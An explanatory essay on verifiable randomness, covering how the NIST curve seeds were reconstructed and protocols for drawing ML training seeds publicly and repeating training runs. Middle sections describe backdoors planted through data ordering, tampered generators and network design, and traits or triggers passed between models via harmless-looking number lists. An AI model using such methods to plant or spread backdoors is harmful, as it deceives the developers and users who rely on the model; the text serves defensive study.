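| The smallest suitable number (Microsoft model) | one in a hundred thousand |

These figures depend on the researchers' judgement of what people would accept, and a stricter public would leave the author fewer choices. They aren't evidence that Brainpool or Microsoft searched for anything. Using a famous constant does limit the author, since a million tries is far fewer than a large agency could make if it chose seeds freely. But the author can still choose among several procedures, and someone who sees only the finished one can't tell how many others the author considered.

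### A published procedure that gave different curves

The same researchers also ran Brainpool's procedure, which starts with the digits of e, and found that the standard's curves below 512 bits did not come from it.

A mistake in the software or the write-up would explain this, and it is not evidence of sabotage. But those curves lacked the assurance that the published procedure was meant to provide. Their users had a seed, a famous constant and a set of instructions, but no computation connecting these to the numbers in their software. A recomputable parameter protects people only if somebody recomputes it. Otherwise, they are still trusting the author.

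### The forgotten joke behind the NIST seeds

The hashing for the NIST curves was correct, but people doubted the seeds, which the NSA produced in 1997 and 1998 and did not explain. People had been suspicious of the agency's designs before then. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes recall in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* that when NIST proposed an NSA signature method in the early 1990s, supporters of the rival RSA system claimed it had a back door.

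After the Snowden reports, Bernstein wrote to Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician associated with the seeds. Solinas replied that they were hashes of a humorous English message, but that he no longer remembered the wording or the exact procedure. He suggested "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" or "Bob and Jerry rule", in a passage reproduced in Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). Bob was Bob Reiter, who had written the code and didn't remember the details either. Someone who had spoken to Solinas recalled that Solinas's computer had since been replaced or upgraded, and that Solinas had tried every similar phrase he could think of without finding a match.

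Other people then tried to find out where the seeds came from. In *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*, Weis (2019) reports asking NIST under the Freedom of Information Act for any documents on the choice of curves. Solinas died in early 2023, and that October Valsorda offered $12,288 for the inputs behind the five main seeds, with half for the first input found and half for the full set. Valsorda promised to triple the sum if the winner gave it to charity. Valsorda expected password crackers to win, since they specialise in guessing phrases from their hashes.

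Finding the phrase would not have completely ruled out a deliberate choice, as Valsorda conceded, because an author can try a million English sentences as easily as a million numbers.

### How Anthropic reconstructed the seeds

The seeds came from lrand48, an ordinary random number generator included with C and started from the computer's clock, rather than from a phrase. In October 2026 an Anthropic employee, without mentioning the joke, asked an internal Claude model how the NSA had generated the seeds, and the model found the answer in under half an hour. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) and news.at's *P-256 und die NSA* describe the model's method.

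The model compared 34 possible combinations with the published values to test the guess that the original program had used a typical random number generator of the 1990s. The guess was based on the seeds for the binary curves, a less common family in the same standard whose arithmetic works on strings of bits. Each seed divides into five 32-bit blocks, and in four of these seeds, all twenty blocks begin with a zero. This is typical of lrand48, which returns numbers of only 31 bits. Infobae gives the odds of such a coincidence as one in 5,810, which was enough to justify a closer look but not to prove that the program had used lrand48.

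The generator keeps a 48-bit state X and updates it by

next X = (25,214,903,917 · X + 11) mod 2⁴⁸.

For the binary curves, each block reveals 31 bits of the state. That leaves 17 unknown bits, or 131,072 possibilities, and the model tried them. The main curves were harder because the NSA's program took only one byte from each output. But the update rule is so simple that the missing bits of successive states are closely related. The model used LLL, a standard algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, to work out which missing bits fitted all the known ones.

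Once the model had a state, it could run the rule backwards. A program that seeds lrand48 from the clock puts the time, in seconds since the beginning of 1970, into the upper 32 bits of the state and the fixed value 13,070 into the lower 16. The model stepped back until it reached a state of this form, then read the time from the upper 32 bits. It recovered ten start times, all between May 1997 and April 1998.

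It is practically impossible for the reconstruction to match the seeds by coincidence. The generator has only 2⁴⁸ states, so it can produce at most 2⁴⁸ of the 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds. An unrelated seed would be among them with probability at most 2⁻¹¹², and the reconstruction reproduces multiple seeds exactly.

Valsorda wrote a separate program to check the result and paid the bounty. The ten winners, who included Weis, donated the $36,864 to the Internet Security Research Group, which runs the free certificate service Let's Encrypt. The research group confirmed the donation in *A Good Day for Cryptography* (Robinson, 2026). Anybody can now repeat the calculation for P-256 by starting the generator with 871,696,354, which stands for 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, and drawing twenty bytes at a time. The 1,842nd draw is the published seed.

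### What the reconstruction leaves unexplained

Most groups of twenty bytes don't give a usable curve, so the NSA's program had to keep trying. News.at reported that the agency published the first candidate that gave a valid curve, but this was not always so. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, lists every valid candidate up to the published ones:

| Curve | Start of the run (UTC) | Position of the published seed | Valid candidates skipped before it |
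|---|---|---|---|
| P-192 | May 18, 1997, 14:45:34 | 139 | 0 |
| P-521 | August 8, 1997, 01:12:04 | 1,136 | 0 |
| P-256 | August 16, 1997, 01:52:34 | 1,842 | 1 |
| P-384 | August 30, 1997, 14:50:08 | 2,688 | 0 |
| P-224 | April 3, 1998, 12:52:07 | 7,026 | 3 |

The list also covers five example curves from the ANSI standard. Across all the runs, 21 candidates were valid and the NSA published ten. The 21 exclude curves whose number of points has more bits than p, which an undocumented rule rejects. Nobody has found a rule that explains why the other eleven were left out. Valsorda suggests that the program may have used the same generator while testing curves, and so skipped some candidates, although the gaps are irregular. A bug that gave the wrong answer half the time would also be consistent with the omissions.

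The seed of the binary curve B-163 is unexplained too. Its first block begins with a 1 bit, so it can't have come from lrand48 in the way the other four binary seeds did. Oddly, the start values for those four are half the clock time.

Nobody knows how the NSA chose the base points of P-224, P-256, P-384 and P-521. A base point is the fixed point that users of a curve multiply by their secret numbers. According to news.at, the base points of P-192 and the five example curves came from the random number generator in FreeLIP, a software library for large-number arithmetic. An unexplained base point matters less than an unexplained seed, at least for ordinary encryption. On a curve with a prime number of points, anyone who could solve the discrete logarithm problem for one base point could solve it for all of them, so an attacker would gain little by choosing a special one.

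### How much choice the clock left

Anthropic showed how a program turned certain clock times into seeds, but it can't show that nobody tried other times. Some reactions therefore went further than the evidence, such as Cook's claim that Anthropic had shown the curves were not seeded with a back door.

Someone who ran the program for every second of a year and always took the first valid curve would still have about 31.5 million curves to choose from, or roughly 2²⁵. By the formula above, that gives a 63% chance of finding a curve with a property that one curve in 31.5 million has. Valsorda's estimate allows a cheat to use any second of 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 valid candidates, which gives about a billion choices, or 2³⁰. By this estimate, the NSA had more choices than an author under the Brainpool model.

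These calculations show that a search was possible, not that anyone ran one, and several facts are evidence against it. The NSA never told anyone about the clock. If it had wanted to search, it could have tried seeds of any kind, not only those that a clock-started generator produces. Even if a dishonest program had used lrand48 only as a convenient source of candidates, a long search within one run would have passed over thousands or millions of valid curves before stopping. The real program never passed over more than three before reaching a main curve. To hide a search, the agency would have had to restart the program with millions of different clock times.

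Such a search would also have required a lot of computation. Valsorda's list has 21 valid curves among roughly 21,750 seeds, or about one in a thousand. Covering every second of a year would have meant testing around 30 billion seeds, unless the secret weakness could be checked faster than the number of points. Software now does the calculations on Valsorda's list in minutes, but in 1997 they were at the limit of what anyone could do.

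The weakness would have to be common. P-256 has about 2²⁵⁶ possible values of b, so if one in 2³⁰ were weak, there would be about 2²²⁶ weak curves. Koblitz and Menezes argued in 2015 that researchers outside the NSA would very probably have discovered such a large class by then, and no one has reported one in the eleven years since. This is a good argument but not a proof. Bernstein and Lange (2024) recall that an older system, based on the remainders of whole numbers, looked secure against general-purpose attacks until researchers analyzed it further and found a better method, which Kraitchik had introduced in 1922.

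The reconstruction does exclude a more elaborate attack. In 2017 Bernstein and Lange described to Koblitz and Menezes a technique for finding a curve in a much smaller class of weak curves, which would have needed about 2⁷⁰ possible seeds to choose from. The technique doesn't work with 2³⁰ seeds, and Valsorda considers it ruled out.

Even a successful search would have given the NSA something less useful than the secret behind Dual EC, because anyone who later discovered the curve's weakness could have used it too. Valsorda had already made this point in 2023 as a reason to doubt that the NSA would have tried.

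It was partly luck that anyone could settle the question. The model could recover the start times because lrand48 is a poor generator with a small state and a simple rule. If Solinas and Reiter had taken the seeds from a good physical source of randomness, they would have been just as honest, but nobody could have confirmed it from the numbers. Publishing the program and its start times with the curves in 2000 would have made the reconstruction unnecessary, but it would not have shown how many other start times they had tried. To limit that number, an author has to give up control of the seed before seeing what it produces.

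## Choosing training seeds and initial weights in public

A trainer can give up control of the seed by committing to everything else about the run, then taking the seed from a number nobody could have known when it made that commitment. How much this protects users depends on how much harm a chosen seed could do, and the evidence on that is uneven.

### What the random numbers determine

The seed can determine the initial weights and the order of the training text. If Alder uses dropout, a common way to stop a model from memorising its data, the seed can also determine which parts of the network the program switches off in each step. In image models, the seed determines how the program crops and recolours the training pictures. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) lists these uses and what an attacker could gain from each.

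The initial weights have to differ from one another, because units that start out identical receive identical corrections and never learn different things. One common rule draws them from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance

2 / (inputs + outputs of the layer).

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a typical initial weight is about 0.016 above or below zero.

A published seed is of little use unless the trainer also names the random number generator, because the same seed can give different numbers in different software. PyTorch, a widely used training framework, has one generator for ordinary processors (Mersenne Twister) and another for graphics processors (Philox). Frameworks also differ in how they get the seed, with JAX requiring the user to supply one and Keras using the fixed text "global_seed" by default.

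### What an attacker can do with them

Someone who controls a model's initial weights can ruin the model without touching its data. *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning* (2019) describes attacks that only rearrange the randomly drawn initial values. On a standard dataset of handwritten digits, where accuracy easily exceeds 98%, the attacked networks never got above 50%, and their error curves during training did not look suspicious. A histogram of the initial weights would not have exposed the attack either, because rearranging values does not change their histogram.

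Changing the order of the data can do similar damage. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov and colleagues, 2021), one reordering cut a classifier's accuracy by 80 percentage points, to about 11%, while another lowered it by less than two points. Prabhu and colleagues say that reordering can also plant backdoors.

An attacker may instead tamper with the random number generator, even without the trainer's involvement. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, altered the random numbers used to certify how large a change in the input a model can withstand. This made the certificates wrong by a factor of up to 81, and the randomness tests that NIST suggests did not detect the altered generator. As far as Prabhu and colleagues know, none of the frameworks they examined runs such a set of tests on its generators.

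Work on large language models is more recent and narrower. *Blind PRNG Hijacking* (2026) describes an undetectable attack that uses a tampered pseudorandom number generator against the watermarks that identify text as machine-written.

None of these experiments planted a backdoor in a large language model by choosing among honest seeds. The attacks on initial weights and data order that have been tested mostly make a model worse, which a developer would notice. The main reason for concern is still theoretical. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that a network's random first layer can contain a secret that only the person who planted it can find.

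Choosing a seed gives an attacker much less control over the initial weights than doctoring the random numbers directly. A 64-bit seed can produce at most 2⁶⁴ sets of initial weights, a tiny share of all possible sets, so a set that an attacker has built for a purpose will practically never be among them. If Alder publishes its seed and a verifier recomputes the initial weights with a trustworthy copy of a standard generator, that rules out rearranged or specially constructed weights, but Alder could still have searched through many seeds for one that produces weights it wants.

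### Traits that pass between models with the same start

A shared starting point can matter even when nobody has tampered with it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pass a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune an unaltered copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the cat, although the lists contained only numbers.

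The effect is much weaker when the student is a different model from the teacher. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) fine-tuned two students on the same million number lists, written by a Qwen model that had been told to love cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from 0 of 1,000 before training.

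A backdoor can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. They fine-tuned a student from the same base model on the teacher's number lists, which contained neither names nor French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. In this version, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the numbers alone.

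### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about the student's first step. Write W₀ for the weights that both models start from, and suppose the teacher has moved a short distance ε in some direction Δ, so that its weights are W₀ + εΔ. Let J be the table of slopes that says how much each output changes when each weight changes, measured at W₀. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about εJΔ. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

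δ = η · Jᵀ(εJΔ),

and the overlap between this move and the teacher's direction is

δ · Δ = ηε · |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

The overlap can't be negative for any input. If the teacher's change affects the outputs on that input, the student moves a little towards the teacher, and so towards the cat preference. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that this depends on the shared start, which gives both models the same table, J. A student that started elsewhere would have its own table, and the overlap would not have to be positive.

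*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only a small step close to the starting point. Real training takes many steps, so Kitkana and Arora (2026) followed the overlap through a whole run in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. They used a small network with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to read digits. The student had the same initial weights but learned only to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

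Across 100 seeds, the students averaged 55% accuracy on real digits, where guessing gives 10%. The overlap was tiny but positive in 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the students still copied the extra outputs as well as before.

### How far the effect depends on shared weights

In later experiments on language models, Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest when the addition was medium-sized and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. One student named the wolf in 50% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 13%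 to 20% when it did not. The researchers saw no effect in Llama 3.1.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must share their initial weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this on small models that differ in known ways and found that the initial weights need not be shared. The table gives their results for Pythia models with 160 million weights, counting the students that had a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any comparison student trained on an unbiased model's numbers.

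| What teacher and student shared | Students above every comparison student | Median gain among those, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The finished base model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Sharing initial weights clearly helped in the Pythia models, but sharing a finished model helped far more. In the OLMo models, those that shared initial weights but were trained on different text did no better than those that shared neither. Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained all the weights with a simpler optimiser, so it is not purely a product of LoRA.

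These results mean that a shared base model could let an attacker pass traits to other people's models. Since Alder's weights are public, an attacker can fine-tune a copy to have some trait, use it to generate harmless-looking text, and publish the text. If Brook later fine-tunes its own copy on that text, Brook's model may pick up part of the trait, and filtering the text for suspicious content won't reliably prevent this. The attack requires both copies to start from the same base model.

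In all these experiments, the trait came from the teacher and the common starting weights were ordinary, so the results are not evidence that anyone can tamper through the seed. The theorem holds for any starting weights, so drawing the seed in public would not stop subliminal learning. At most it would stop a trainer from picking a seed whose model passes on traits unusually well. Nobody in these studies searched for such a seed, though Tang and colleagues found that the strength of the effect varies between models trained from different seeds.

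### A protocol for drawing the seed

A randomness beacon is a public service that publishes a new, unpredictable random number at fixed times and signs it. NIST has operated one that publishes 512 bits every minute. With a beacon, Alder could draw its seed as follows, where H is a hash function:

1. Alder hashes its code, the list of its training documents and its settings, and enters the result C in a public log. The settings name the generator and the exact beacon output that Alder will use, say the one for noon the next day. From then on, Alder can't adjust the data or the network's design to suit the seed.
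2. Alder waits for that output, R. Nobody knew R when C entered the log, so Alder could not have tried out the seed beforehand.
3. Alder computes the seed s = H(C, R). Because C is part of it, a different list of documents would have led to different initial weights. Alder therefore can't train on one list and later present the run as training on another.
4. Alder expands s with the named generator into the initial weights, the data order and all other random choices. If the generator is a well-known one, this stops rearranged weights and also a home-made generator with a secret like the one in Dual EC.
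5. Alder publishes the hash of the initial weights before training starts. Anyone can recompute the weights and compare. This stops Alder from naming a more convenient starting point afterwards.

The trainer must name the beacon output in advance. A beacon that publishes every minute produces 1,440 numbers a day, and a trainer free to choose among them would have 1,440 possible seeds, much as the NSA could have chosen among start times.

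The list of documents should contain a hash of each one. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger that commits to document identifiers and the initial weights before training, but an identifier binds the trainer to a document's content only if it is computed from that content. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) has the trainer sign the root of a hash tree that covers the data, their order and the starting network. The beacon is still needed because neither scheme limits how the trainer picks the initial weights.

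The recomputation in step 5 takes little computing power compared with training, but its result has to match bit for bit. Programs use logarithms and cosines to turn evenly spread random numbers into ones that follow a bell curve, and different chips may round these functions differently in the last digit. Alder should therefore specify the software version and the type of processor, or generate the initial weights on an ordinary processor even if it trains on graphics chips. The verifier should get the generator from an independent source, in case someone has tampered with Alder's copy.

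The protocol doesn't protect against the planted web pages described earlier, because Alder commits to them along with the rest of its data. It also doesn't prevent a backdoor in the design of the network. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) shows that such a backdoor can survive complete retraining from new weights on a new dataset. Committing to the code at least preserves the design so that others can inspect it.

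### A seed made from the data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a scheme without a beacon, as part of a larger method for checking recorded training runs. The trainer hashes every training document d₁ to dₐ, joins the hashes, adds a 32-bit number r of its own choice, and hashes the result:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r).

The scheme protects against two kinds of forgery. A dishonest trainer might claim to have started from "random" weights that are close to the ones it wants to end with. Statistical tests for randomness are too loose to prevent this. The trainer might also design training examples that push the weights in a chosen direction, which requires knowing the weights when the program reads those examples. With this seed, changing one bit of one document gives new initial weights and a completely new data order, so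 the trainer can't prepare such examples in advance.

Choi and colleagues' method is much weaker against a seed search, which they did not design it to prevent. They include r so that trainers can run several experiments on the same data, and r alone allows about 4.3 billion seeds. A trainer could get a fresh set by adding a space to one document. Replacing r with a beacon output that the trainer has named in advance would remove this freedom to choose seeds while keeping the protection against forged runs.

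The scheme does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates data during training and no complete list of the data exists at the start. If the data arrive in large portions, the trainer can compute a new seed for each portion.

### Several contributors and the last mover

With a beacon, Brook has to trust the beacon's operator. If the operator secretly tells Alder tomorrow's output, Alder can make trivial changes to its settings until H(C, R) gives a seed it likes, and only then enter C in the log.

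Several parties can share this responsibility. A university, a competitor of Alder's and Brook each pick a random number and publish a commitment to it. Once all the commitments are public, they reveal the numbers, and Alder hashes them together with C. If at least one party picked its number at random and kept it secret until the reveal, nobody could have predicted the seed. Brook doesn't need to trust anyone else if it takes part, but companies that discover the model a year later have to trust at least one of the contributors.

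The party that reveals its number last already knows all the others, so it can compute the seed before anyone else. If it dislikes the result, it can claim a computer failure and withhold its number. The others then have to continue without that number or start again, and either way the last party has had a choice between two seeds. Ten colluding parties that reveal last would have up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 choices, because each can reveal or withhold its number.

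A delay function removes this advantage. It is a calculation that takes a long time even on many processors, because each step needs the result of the one before, but whose result others can check quickly. The best-known example starts from a number x and squares it T times, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number N:

y = x^(2^T) mod N.

The parties compute x from all the revealed numbers, square it repeatedly to get y, and make the seed from y instead of x. Suppose they have ten minutes to reveal their numbers and the squaring takes at least an hour on the fastest available chips. The last party then can't work out what seed would result in time to decide whether to reveal its number.

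This depends on a realistic estimate of the fastest chips, since a machine ten times faster than estimated would finish in six minutes. Anyone who knows the prime factors of N can also shorten the exponent and compute y almost at once. N is another published parameter that could contain a hidden channel, so the parties must either generate it in a way that nobody learns the factors or use a delay function that doesn't need such a number.

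### What a seed search costs

The beacon matters most for properties that a trainer can recognise in the initial weights, because testing for them is so cheap. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six arithmetic operations per weight and token, and the cost of just running a model at two. At twenty tokens per weight, Alder's model would train on 140 billion tokens. Compare this with generating initial weights and running the untrained model on 1,000 tokens:

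| | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Complete training run | 6 × 7 billion × 140 billion | about 6 × 10²¹ |
| Test of one set of initial weights | 2 × 7 billion × 1,000 | about 1.4 × 10¹³ |

With the budget for one training run, Alder could test about 420 million seeds. By the rule from the previous section, it could expect to find initial weights with a property that occurs in one set in 420 million. If the property appears only in the trained model, testing each seed takes a full training run, so searching for a one-in-a-thousand property would take a thousand runs.

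The evidence is mixed on whether initial weights have properties worth searching for. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that an untrained language model is already biased toward certain tokens, that the bias depends on the seed, and that traces of it remain detectable throughout training. Those traces may not be useful, however. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) followed models that differed only in initial weights or data order for up to a trillion tokens of training, and found that their behaviour tended to converge with enough training on the same data. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) links the size of the initial weights to a model's resistance to manipulated inputs. This influence also shrinks with more training, although the mathematics behind that result assumes a simpler error function than a language model has.

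So the properties that take the least compute to search for may not matter much in the end. In an intermediate case, if a property became visible after 1% of training, a trainer could try a hundred seeds with the compute of one full run. This would not work well for subliminal learning through number lists in Pythia, because Tang and colleagues found that it stayed weak for much of training and then rose sharply, at different times in different models.

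Fine-tuning is different because a trainer can do thousands of short runs. A seed search there could directly target the finished model's behaviour, so Alder should draw a public seed for its fine-tuning stage as well. It should also do so for generating any training text that another model writes. Nief and colleagues found that the seed used to generate the number lists had far more influence on subliminal learning than the seed used to train the student. If Alder generates such text before committing to its data, it can search those seeds freely, and the later beacon output does not prevent this.

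### Abandoned and restarted runs

A trainer who dislikes the seed can also abandon the run and draw another. Large training runs fail for ordinary reasons, such as broken chips or a sudden jump in training error, so an abandoned run is not suspicious in itself. But if Alder makes fifty attempts and reports only the last, it has had fifty seeds to choose from. Stopping right after step 4 costs Alder almost no money, because it can test the initial weights before training starts.

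Alder could make all the attempts at once. The day before the beacon output, it enters a thousand commitments in the log, each with a trivial difference in the settings. After the output appears, it computes a thousand seeds, picks one, and never mentions the other 999 entries. To prevent this, Alder has to announce a single commitment under its own name, and verifiers have to search the log for others. They would still miss a commitment made under the name of a subsidiary they don't know about.

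The remedy is to make every attempt visible. Alder numbers its runs, logs each one before drawing its seed, and publishes a short account of any it abandons, including the last checkpoint. Verifiers can then count the attempts. If three runs failed before one succeeded, Alder would have drawn only four seeds, which is very few for a search. But Alder would need a good explanation for two hundred runs that were all abandoned within a minute of the draw.

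If training crashes, Alder can load the last checkpoint, including the random number generator's state, and continue with the same random numbers. If it wants to make a change, such as skipping a batch of text that caused trouble, it should log the change and the checkpoint's hash, name a future beacon output, and derive a new seed from all three. Computing the seed from the checkpoint alone would be unsafe, because Alder could stop at slightly different steps until it got a seed it liked.

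### Models whose seeds nobody committed to

A commitment comes too late for a model that already exists. If Alder published a hash of last year's seed today, it would only keep Alder from later changing its claim about which seed it used. Outsiders can still test that claim if the developer has released enough material.

Tang and colleagues did this for PolyPythia, a set of small open models. According to its documentation, three of the models had the same data order as the original Pythia model but different initial weights. Their first saved checkpoints agreed with this, differing from the original by about √2 times the size of the weights, which is the normal distance between two independent sets of random numbers. But in the checkpoint after the first training step, the random weights were exactly those of the original. The saved initial weights had been replaced, and the three models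 had in fact started training from the same weights as Pythia.

To confirm this, the researchers examined spare rows that belong to no token in the table of word representations. The training text never uses these rows, so training only shrinks them and leaves their proportions unchanged. In the finished models, these rows matched the replaced weights almost perfectly, with a cosine similarity above 0.999999997.

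They also checked the data order by looking at which rare tokens a model had not yet been trained on at each early checkpoint. Three other models had been trained on data in a different order from the one documented. Nothing suggests bad intent, and the project had published far more than most developers do. But other researchers had no reason to doubt the stated seeds until somebody checked them. Checking the hash of the initial weights is also not enough, because the program may not have used those weights.

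Spare rows could help with models for which only the finished weights are public, provided the model has such rows and training changed them only by shrinking them. If the developer names a seed and the code that used it, anyone can recompute the rows and compare their proportions with those in the finished weights. Even an unnamed seed might be recoverable if it has only 32 bits. If computing a few rows takes a thousandth of a second, a thousand processors could try all 4.3 billion seeds in about 72 minutes. A seed taken from the clock would be even easier to recover. Prabhu and colleagues calculate, for a different attack, that a ten-second window measured in microseconds leaves only about 23 unknown bits.

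As with the NIST curves, recovering a seed doesn't reveal how many others the developer tried. The original Pythia model used the seed 1234. People would accept perhaps a hundred seeds as equally obvious, so a developer searching among them could find only fairly common properties, unless they also varied the settings. If a model's seed looks arbitrary or wasn't recorded, users have only the developer's word that no other seeds were tried.

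## Repeating a training run exactly

Once Alder has fixed its data, code, settings and seed, a verifier can repeat the whole run, hash the resulting weights and compare that hash with the published one. If the two match, the declared procedure produces the published file, so nobody can have trained on undeclared text or edited the weights afterwards unless the verifier's software makes the same changes. Brook doesn't have to repeat the run itself, because everyone who downloads the model can rely on one repetition by somebody they trust.

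The drawback, apart from the cost, is that honest repetitions usually don't match.

### Why two honest runs disagree

Training programs store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. A 32-bit number has 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100 million, the numbers that fit this format are 8 apart, so adding 1 changes nothing:

(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0

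(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1.

The order of the additions affects the result. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of small units and then combines their partial sums in an order that depends on the hardware and software.

On one type of machine, two runs can differ for several reasons:

- Many units add to the same place in memory, and whichever finishes first goes first.
- The software times several versions of an operation and picks the fastest, which may not be the same one next time.
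- A different number of GPUs splits the sums in different places and can change the order in which the program reads the training text.

Between types of machine there are more:

- Chips with different numbers of units and different memory sizes divide the same sum differently.
- Some chips compute a·b + c with one rounding and others with two, the difference that also spoils repeated compression.
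- Apple's GPUs replace the numbers closest to zero with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default.
- Given the same seed, one PyTorch function produced identical random numbers on five types of GPU only up to 40,960 at a time.

Each difference is tiny, but every training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the differences grow. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained an image classifier on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same seed, software version and deterministic settings. The three models had accuracies between 89.9% and 90.7%, and each had a different hash.

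PyTorch's deterministic settings can make training repeatable on one platform and one software release. But Hatta (2026) points out in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that they generally don't guarantee the same bits on another kind of GPU or with another version. Results vary more with lower-precision number formats. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that splitting a model across four GPUs instead of two changed 18 times as many of its predicted tokens with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

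### Recording how the trainer rounded

Srivastava and colleagues' solution lets the trainer and the verifier use different GPUs. It has five steps:

1. Alder computes in 64-bit arithmetic, although the finished weights will have only 32 bits. Differences between GPUs then first appear in the extra digits.
2. After every layer of the network, Alder's program rounds the results to 32 bits, which removes nearly all of these differences.
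3. Where a result lies close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, the program logs which way it went.
4. The verifier repeats the training with the same rounding and follows the log wherever its own GPU would have rounded the other way.
5. Both sides hash the weights at regular intervals and combine the hashes into a tree with a single root, like the one in a public log.

The third step is necessary because rounding alone fails when the two machines' results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. Suppose the program rounded to whole numbers, and Alder's GPU computed 2.4999 where the verifier's computed 2.5001. Alder would get 2 and the verifier 3, and the two runs would diverge from there. With the log, the verifier also uses 2.

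However, the program must not log every rounding direction. If Alder's GPU computes 2.9999 and the verifier's GPU computes 3.0001, both correctly round to 3, but Alder's rounds up and the verifier's rounds down. If the verifier copied "up", it would get 4. The program therefore logs a direction only when the result is further than a set threshold from the rounded value. It chooses this threshold separately for each type of layer.

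If the roots match, the verifier has confirmed the run. If they don't, the two parties compare hashes further down the tree until they find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 comparisons. A judge with little computing power can then repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it to see who is wrong. This also protects Alder, because a verifier can't simply allege that something went wrong.

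The researchers tested the method on two small models and three types of GPU (A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti). The weights matched exactly for every pair of GPUs.

| | ResNet-50, trained from scratch | GPT-2, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 23 million | 117 million |
| Ordinary training, per step | 24 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Trainer, per step | 28 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Verifier, per step | 31 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
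| Compressed log, per step | 91–96 MB | 18–20 MB |

Storage is the main obstacle. Each GPT-2 step covered 512 tokens, so the log takes up at least 35 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a log for Alder's 140 billion tokens would take up about 4.9 petabytes, and a model with seven billion weights would need more per token than GPT-2 does. Almost all of the logged data goes unused, because the verifier had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step, but nobody yet knows how to predict which values will need correcting.

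The log also lets a dishonest trainer influence the result slightly. If Alder knows which GPU the verifier will use, it can work out where that GPU would round differently from its own and pick the direction it prefers. With twenty such places, it can choose among 2²⁰, or about a million, slightly different results. Srivastava and colleagues argue that a trainer can't use this to plant a backdoor of its choice, since every such model still comes from the declared data and settings. They also found that models trained on different GPUs differed by 1.1 on their measure of distance between weights, compared with 133 for models trained with different data orders. This is reassuring but not a proof, and they leave open what a trainer could achieve by manipulating the log.

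### Fixing the order of the sums

A trainer can avoid logs by making every machine add in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes RepOps, a software library that does this. To multiply two matrices, a program computes a separate sum for each entry of the result. RepOps lets the GPU compute different entries in parallel and in any order, but adds the terms within each entry one after another in a fixed order.

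How much this slows training depends heavily on the hardware. For a Llama model with about one billion weights, RepOps increased training time by 67% on an A100 GPU and by 374% on the older T4. The 2025 version worked only with 32-bit numbers and a single GPU, but developers train large models on many GPUs with shorter, faster number formats.

CertiSum removes the rounding instead. In the 4-bit format it uses, every number is one of a few simple values, such as 0.5 or 3, times a power of two that it shares with 31 others. All the products in a sum are therefore whole multiples of one small unit. If the absolute values of these multiples add up to less than 2²⁴, every partial sum fits in 24 binary digits, so the GPU never has to round and the order of addition doesn't matter. In the researchers' tests, 99.2% of matrix multiplication results needed no more than 24 digits. CertiSum uses a quick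 check to try to prove that a result needs no rounding. If the check can't prove it, CertiSum computes the result exactly by a slower method.

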